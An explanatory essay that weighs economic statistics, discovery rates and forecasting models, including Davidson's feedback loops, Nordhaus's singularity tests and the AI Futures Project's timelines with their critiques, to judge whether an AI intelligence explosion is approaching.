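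A singularity also requires technology as a whole to change, not just AI. A better battery design changes very little until a company builds a factory, finds enough electricity to run it and persuades customers to switch. These changes would eventually affect investment, output, prices and wages, which governments measure.

### Three loops at three speeds

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a Forethought report, separates three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and anything else that runs on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so that the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

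| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | 65% alone, 75% with software | A further 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% alone, 90% with the other two | A further 10^5 |

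Accelerating progress here means that each step in capability takes less time than the last. The percentages are the report's own judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slower loops, chips and production, have better odds than software. For chips, this is because research has historically had much higher returns than in software. For production, the argument is mostly arithmetic. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot design accelerates growth unless raw materials run short. This is plausible, but nobody has yet run a factory that builds factories, so the 80% estimate has less evidence behind it than the 50% estimate.

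Delays also differ within a loop. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to match the existing stock of AI chips would take about a year, judging by the growth of NVIDIA's sales. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, partly because AI companies can record their own employees' work and train on it. Chip research relies on know-how that specialists at other companies pass on to apprentices, and it requires physical experiments.

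If the software estimate is right, AI could improve greatly before anyone builds a new factory. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has been needed for each jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone might provide about four more. Little of this improvement would appear in economic statistics until people put the resulting AI to work.

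### Explosive growth and the slowest task

Economists disagree about what would happen to the economy once AI could do every job. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years.

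One explanation is that for most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more AI workers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give three arguments that build on this:

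1. If AI can replace people everywhere, labour becomes something that companies manufacture. Doubling the machines and the AI workers then doubles output even with no new technology. The larger workforce also finds more ideas, so output more than doubles.
2. The number of AI workers could grow as fast as companies can make chips, whereas the human workforce grows by around 1% a year.
3. If AI took over a large share of the economy's tasks within a few years, output would rise very quickly during those years, whatever happened afterwards.

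Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and thought few were likely to be decisive. They still concluded only that such growth is plausible, and left open how much regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow it.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make the best-known objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that overall growth is limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Farming, for example, became so productive that it shrank to a small part of rich economies, so further gains in farming now barely affect total output.

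The limit works the same way as a shortage of computation in AI research. If an economy consists of ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and AI makes nine of them a million times as productive, total output rises only tenfold.

Tenfold growth over eight years would average 33% a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition, and then growth would stop. Over thirty years it would average 8% a year. So this kind of bottleneck limits total growth but doesn't rule out a short explosion, which is what the third argument predicts.

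A second reply is that no human bottleneck would remain if AI could do every task. The economist William Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. By the same reasoning, an economy that has automated 99% of its tasks may still have to wait for people, while a fully automated one does not. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept this in principle, and some versions of their model produce a singularity when machines do everything.

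Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that innovation keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would learn the new tasks faster than anyone could invent them.

Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with people, though. Crops need a season to grow, and mines and power stations take years to build. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since one of the first electronic computers, so physical inputs need not grow in step with output. Computing is the most favourable example, however, and the amount of wheat needed for a loaf of bread has not fallen by a similar factor.

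The objection is strongest against forecasts of explosive growth soon after AI takes over AI research, when people would still do many other jobs. It is weaker against Erdil and Besiroglu's claim about an economy in which AI can do every job.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus turned this question about substitution into tests that economists can repeat every year. The final version of these tests appeared in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), but the results below come from the 2017 draft.

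The model behind the tests has two inputs: labour, and "information capital" such as computers and software, which improves at a steady rate h. If the two are poor substitutes, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. If they are good substitutes, information capital eventually does almost all the work. Because it is itself something the economy produces, output then grows at a rate of approximately

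h + s × (Y/K)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. As the capital improves, Y/K rises at the rate h. If h is 10% a year, the second term doubles every seven years, and so growth keeps accelerating. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20% a year, and ran six tests on US data up to about 2015.

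| Measure | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, so the test is ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly from 1960 |
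| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose slowly |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | Rises, if official figures miss the gains from better computers | No broad rise |

Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital both moved in the predicted direction, but slowly. At its recent pace, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100. In the simulation, growth passes 20% at that level.

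Nordhaus also tested whether spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise overall growth by making the fastest-improving industries a larger part of the economy. He compared changes in prices and spending for 89 categories of consumer goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Spending had shifted slightly the other way, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods were a partial exception, since their prices fell steadily while their share of spending rose. Even a positive result would have implied only faster growth, because unlimited growth in the model has to come from production.

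According to the introduction reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), the published article still tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near, and it presented the tests as a source of early warnings.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes the oddity that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because the economy accumulates ever better computers, not because computers invent better ones. The tests therefore concern a different mechanism from recursive self-improvement. Some of them would still detect a self-improvement explosion once it reached the wider economy, since output per worker would have to rise in either case.

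The projected date deserves less weight than the test results because it assumes that capital's share will keep rising linearly, while the hypothesis being tested is that the economy will stop following linear trends. Nordhaus calls such projections "primitive". A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity*, a forum discussion of the article, took the results as evidence against a singularity soon. Based on economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of one by 2100 at under 50%, but would still assign a meaningful probability to one arriving soon.

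### The American economy in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). This is how much it would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. The rate varies widely between quarters. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The agency's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4%. Productivity growth has recovered from its 2007–2019 average of 1.5%, but only to about its average since 1947 of 2.2%, so Nordhaus's most important test remains negative.

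Labour's share of income is more unusual. Workers received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. On Nordhaus's definition, capital received the other 47.3%. At the 2017 draft's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80%. It would still get there close to 2100, so by this measure the economy is about where Nordhaus's projection would have put it. To reach 80% within ten years, the share would have to rise about seven times as fast.

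A building boom could produce much of this without any self-improvement. National accounts count a data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not its AI turns out to be useful. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the first estimate for the quarter, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% while housing investment fell by 3.3%. We would expect this pattern from companies buying servers.

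When a US company buys a server made in Asia, the purchase adds to investment but the import subtracts the same amount, so measured growth does not change. Niu Zhanlin (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*, an article for the Chinese news service Cailian Press, reports that trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth in the quarter. Spending within the United States therefore contributed about 7.5 points, including spending on foreign goods. The boom's direct contribution to growth came mainly from construction, software and other work done in the country.

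The boom also has indirect effects. Consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 4.2%, and Niu attributes much of this to wealthy households whose shares had gone up, partly because of enthusiasm about AI. A boom can also raise productivity, because companies meet extra demand with the staff they already have. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change.

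The boom could also lower labour's share, since much of the money goes to chipmakers with high profit margins and few employees. The boom can't be the whole explanation, because capital's share was already rising in the early 2000s. Nordhaus did not know why, but suspected that housing and measurement problems explained part of the increase.

A sustained rise in productivity across industries that do not make or house computers would be harder to explain by a boom, but there is little sign of such a rise. Productivity in manufacturing, where the chip production loop would have to work, fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019.

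### Whether discoveries have sped up

Economic output is slow to reflect technical change, so two METR researchers, Cunningham and Rush (2026), looked at discoveries directly in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They collected all the public records they could find in security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. They counted discoveries whether or not AI contributed to them. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and they warn that some mistakes probably remain.

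Security flaws show the sharpest rise. The last column of the table converts the 2026 counts to a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, is the best-documented case. Cunningham and Rush could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws, and people or companies connected with AI reported another nine. Experts had been examining this code for decades, so the flaws were not easy to find, but a claimed flaw is easy to check by writing a program that exploits it and seeing whether the program works. Anthropic has said that engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find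 flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

These counts probably overstate the practical change. The more serious categories of flaw generally grew less, and one tracking company found that the number of flaws attackers used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose by 45%. That gap may narrow, because attacks often come months or years after disclosure. Searching old code can also produce a burst of discoveries that ends when the old flaws run out.

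The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up before capable AI arrived are a better guide. By August, AI had helped to solve two problems from such lists and half of another. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved it in three or more dimensions with a counterexample that a computer can check by routine algebra.

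Cunningham and Rush consider this weak evidence of acceleration because the lists are short. They found a clearer rise in solutions to the many problems left by Paul Erdős, but the dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons they can't explain. When they wrote, none of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved since 2003, but an OpenAI system has since solved one.

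Algorithms matter most for self-improvement, and here Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven series:

- The time needed to train a small language model called nanoGPT to a fixed standard fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Five of the improvements credited AI, and they account for a fairly small part of the total.
- An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which is not exceptional for that contest.
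- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Its developers have credited a language model with one change, which made it 0.6% faster.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in 2024 but only 0.6% faster in 2025.
- The record for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia had not changed since 2023, and improved solutions to a public library of optimisation problems were not arriving any faster.
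- The exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows for very large matrices, had fallen by only 0.0024 in six improvements since 2010.

Cunningham and Rush call this somewhat puzzling, because one research team reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. They suggest several explanations. People may have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws than for better algorithms. Some problems may suit AI less well or leave poorer records. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, which would hide the discoveries that matter for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic had also restricted how much its public Fable 5 model would help outsiders develop frontier AI.

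The secrecy explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't cover chess programs or scheduling software, which have little to do with training AI. For those, a lack of effort or real difficulty seems more likely.

One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, changed within three months. OpenAI published a faster method of matrix multiplication in October 2026, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The exponent fell by about 0.12, roughly fifty times as much as in the previous six improvements combined, and it can fall no further.

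### How soon the statistics would react

Economic statistics could also change abruptly, and they reach the public later. The first estimate of third-quarter growth came a month after the quarter ended, and the next estimate raised the figure from 3.4% to 4.3%. Companies may need years to reorganise around a new technology before it affects their output.

A small, fast-growing sector can go unnoticed in economic statistics for years. Suppose that AI-run production starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every six months while everything else stays the same. It adds 0.3% to total output in the first year, 1.2% in the second, 4.7% in the third and 18% in the fourth. The first two increases could be lost in ordinary fluctuations. Growth would therefore look normal after the first year, although the economy would be three years away from Nordhaus's threshold.

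Naam cites the lack of runaway acceleration as one reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The economic data are strong evidence that an explosion has not already spread through the economy. They are weaker evidence against one that has begun inside an AI company, and they provide very little evidence about whether one might begin next year. At about three months per new model, the software loop could run four times in the period covered by a single annual productivity figure.

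## Forecasting models that turn the evidence into dates

Because national statistics react slowly, forecasters extend faster-moving measures, such as computing power, time horizons and labour uplift. To get a date, they choose a trend to extend and the point on it where a stage begins. The choice of point gets less attention than the choice of trend, but it can change the date just as much.

### Kurzweil's 2045

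The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecast of this kind in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and that all human brains together perform about 10^26. He extrapolated the long fall in the price of computation and expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one human brain around 2020 and of all human brains by the mid-2040s. Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because a trillion dollars of yearly spending would by then buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

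Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion, which does not follow from the price trend. His calculation has the price of computation falling tenfold about every two and a half years. If he had required only that a year's new machines equal all human brains in computing power, the same trend and spending would have given a date around 2022.

Kurzweil also argued from a much longer history, using fifteen lists of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. He plotted the milestones and showed that the gaps between them kept shrinking. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had gathered such lists for his own work, objected that choosing milestones depends on judgement, not measurement. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the gaps would shrink even if change had not sped up. Using fifteen lists guards against one compiler's quirks but not against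 a bias that all fifteen share. Modis also expected the exponential curves to flatten into S-shapes.

Later forecasters kept the comparison with the brain but dropped the milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its current model, describes how these forecasts developed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain, rather than run one, and allowed for better algorithms. Her median date for human-level AI was 2050. Tom Davidson then added the help that AI would give to AI research, and got 2040.

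According to a retrospective quoted in the forum discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, both forecasts were close on chip prices and companies' willingness to spend, but they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 200% a year to a 59,000-fold gain. With newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

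### How a trend becomes a date

Most recent forecasts start from time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. Suppose that the best AI in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and that AI could take over a research engineer's job once its horizon reached a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 125-fold, or almost seven doublings. AI would reach that point in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in spring 2030 if it doubled every seven.

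Both rates have some support. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. METR later used revised tasks to estimate a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, so the table includes a three-month column.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
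|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | December 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Three working years | 8.6 | May 2028 | January 2029 | March 2031 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | October 2028 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

These dates depend almost entirely on two assumptions. One is that the doubling time stays the same for years, across task lengths that nobody has tested. The other is that AI can do the job once it reaches a particular horizon. No experiment supports choosing a horizon of a year over a month or a decade, and that choice shifts the table's dates for a single doubling time by nearly two years or more.

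The starting point matters too, though less. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. Requiring more reliability has a similar effect. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes in February 2026, 10.7 doublings short of a working year. At the same four-month rate, AI would reach a horizon of one working year at 80% reliability in September 2029.

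### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project starts from the same extrapolation and tries to account for factors that could speed up or slow down the trend. Its model tracks the supply of computation, human researchers and AI labour, and converts them into effective compute. Growth in these supplies can slow as chips, energy and investors' money run short, which makes the forecast dates later. Help from AI speeds up the growth of effective compute and makes the dates earlier. The group runs many simulations with different settings and reports the spread of dates. Some settings come from data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

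The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The December 2025 version predicted when an AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons and guessing the horizon an AC would need. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered this a huge weakness because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the threshold.

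One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, or 4.25 doublings, which takes 21 months and puts AC in May 2028.

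This calculation is simple, but the date it gives is sensitive to the inputs. The doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling every two months and an AC in spring 2027. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's usual trend, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who felt progress was slower. If we keep five months but start from an uplift of 1.2, the upper end of the range he took from METR's trials with developers, the date becomes May 2029.

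The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extends that relationship and guesses how much a company with an AC would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, as well as on AI capability.

The stage after AC in the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Perfect coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but a company still has limited chips to run them on, so further gains must come mainly from better experiments. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. In August, Lifland assumed that the best researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. How long AI takes to close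 that gap depends on how quickly its taste improves, and the group's three forecasters used noticeably different rates.

Progress after that depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. The condition is the same as r exceeding 1, with taste in place of the number of AI researchers. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 43% chance within three.

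The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland raised those two figures to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. In August, Brendan Halstead set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. These adjustments are reasonable, and the group publishes them, but they make the final dates partly a matter of opinion. Kokotajlo trusts the model more on when automation will arrive than on what follows it.

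### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

The group is better known for a story than for this model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the title as the group's central forecast. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

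At the launch, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. The others' medians were later still, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, though a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true.

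The table tracks the two forecasters who have been involved throughout, but the milestone they forecast changes. The superhuman coder milestone used in 2025 was slightly more demanding than an AC, and a SAR is more demanding than either.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (AC) | 2032 (AC) |
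| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (AC) | January 2030 (AC) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

The December 2025 delay came mainly from changes to the group's model rather than new evidence about AI. The group had rebuilt the model and become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That change made the model's dates for coding automation three to five years later, a larger effect than that of everything the group had observed since April. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that with his own settings, the date moved about two years, from 2027 to 2029.

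By April 2026 the dates were coming forward again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons:

- they had switched to METR's revised set of tasks;
- METR had tested new models, including Opus 4.6;
- they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland) instead of every 5.5;
- Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one.

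In a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one moves the date another six months earlier. Only part of this change came from faster AI progress, because some of the shorter doubling time was due to METR's choice of new tasks, and the lower requirement reflected how impressive Kokotajlo found Opus 4.6.

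In August, the forecasters used all three methods of locating AC. Lifland and colleagues gave these ranges:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people used the same model and data to forecast when an AC would arrive. Their median dates differed by 26 months and their late estimates by 40 years, but their early estimates were much closer together.

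Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date with his settings. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods were not very independent, because one person chose the settings for all three and all three depend on the same forecast of how fast AI capabilities will grow. The group admits it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though the forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their settings.

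### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues drew from it a figure of 1.7 for the acceleration due to AI alone, and calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the fastest of the three, had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

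The group made several new forecasts of when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
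| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first date in the table depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. In the fourth row, the July date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, and the December date on the assumption that staff accurately reported how much AI helped them. The simplest methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. Staff could also have exaggerated the help they got, which would make the forecasts based on their reports too early.

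For the last row, the group kept the August model and its range of settings, ran the simulations, and discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining runs, AI already had good research taste, and in the middle case it matched a median human researcher by September. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the runs that met both requirements had AI's help growing less steeply than in most of the runs that met only the first.

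Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but it works badly when the model itself is in doubt, because the filtered runs still assume that the model is right and only its settings were off. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the August model and thought a figure of 1.7 would be 40% likely if the model was wrong. The figure was only 4% likely under the model, so seeing it should cut that person's confidence to 29%. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model but could not reach strong conclusions, and they warned that they had published in a hurry.

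The group concluded from all this that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Its members put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Lifland had put even odds on an AC by January 2030. He now expected a SAR, a harder milestone, at least two years before that. Kokotajlo had put even odds on a SAR before 2029.

The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group adopted this condition explicitly in August, after finding that some members had been allowing for political delays and others had not. It makes the forecasts easier to compare, but readers can mistake them for overall probabilities. If a SAR is 60% likely in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules it out, the overall chance is 42%. The group is also calling for an industry-wide pause, which would break the assumption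 behind its forecasts.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide how AI develops, and that the people who predicted its technical progress well have a worse record in these areas. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up but whose political ones mostly did not. A good record on capabilities is therefore a reason to trust the conditional forecast more than any guess about whether its condition will hold.

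### The dispute over the curve

The group's methods had already drawn heavy criticism in 2025. In the most detailed attack, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected that the group had presented the scenario as the product of rigorous modelling when the dates depended heavily on the group's choice of curves. Lifland revised the model while titotal was finishing the article, and titotal thought the revision answered some of the objections but not most.

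The most important curve was "superexponential", with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings, however many there are, fit into 50 months. An infinite horizon in a little over four years therefore follows from the curve's shape, as in Ord's example of an improvement loop that keeps getting shorter.

With such a curve, the forecast date depends surprisingly little on the measured horizon of today's AI. The curve reaches a horizon of one working year in 34 months if it starts from one hour, and in 46 months if it starts from one second. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the date by only a year, whereas with steady five-month doublings it would delay the date by almost five years.

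The group replies that the curve has to go to infinity at some point, because no finite horizon would describe an AI that did better than people at tasks of every length. This is a fair argument that the trend will steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right amount. The current model lets users choose a plain exponential instead.

Epoch AI has since tested how well several curves, including a hyperbolic curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, predicted data they had not been fitted to. On three of four measures of AI capability, one of them the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. This suggests that progress sped up and then continued at the faster pace. The result favours titotal's side of the argument for the period it covers, though a straight line can look like the best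 fit until shortly before a curve turns upwards.

The group has also said that it formed its views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published the time-horizon graph. This answers the criticism that the scenario rests entirely on one badly chosen curve. But it also means that the calculation was more a later check on the forecast than its source, and not a very demanding one, because it has so many adjustable settings.

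### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made many predictions that could be proved wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored the ones for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of each measure with the predicted pace. On average, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, with more data, their estimate was about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

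The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, would rise 13 points to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5 points. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research was well behind schedule, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

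The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which gives between 58% and 66%. In the same data, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

One of the grades depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the group had circulated a graph of future time horizons that did not match its own model. The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model. The group disclosed the error and reported both figures, but people who saw only the graph had been shown a faster forecast than the model supported.

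At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This method assumes that a scenario that was roughly right about 2025 will be roughly right about later years. The early predictions were mostly about better benchmarks, larger data centres and higher revenue, which were already following clear trends. The scenario's best-known claims are about 2027, and nobody can check them yet.

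Some predictions about mid-2026 were wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and Lifland and colleagues doubted that leading American companies had reached the level of security described in the story. Both predictions were about what governments and companies would do, which fits Nardo's argument.

In August, AI's contribution to research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, it was five months ahead, based on METR's evidence. AI's contribution probably didn't grow that much in three months. More likely, the earlier estimate was too low, the later one is too high, or both.

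### How much rests on one report

Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced their new dates more than any other single factor. Much of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders cannot check the number the forecast takes from that assessment.

It is also sensitive to that number. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.24. One of the estimates Kokotajlo used in August was a labour uplift of 1.7 for AI research as a whole, which Redwood Research's formula converts to an acceleration of 1.23. A result at the bottom of METR's range would therefore have been almost no surprise and given little reason to move the dates.

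Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became uneasy with the conclusions people drew from them. One remaining worry is computing power for experiments, because a company whose researchers became more productive would naturally give them more chips. If Anthropic had twice its usual computing power, Redwood Research's formula would attribute an acceleration of about 1.5 to AI labour instead of 1.7, out of a total of 1.9.

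Tadepalli also tests the reported uplifts by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. An uplift of 7 multiplies research output by 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and losing 91% of the computation for experiments would divide output by about as much. An uplift of 7 would therefore imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that computation, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

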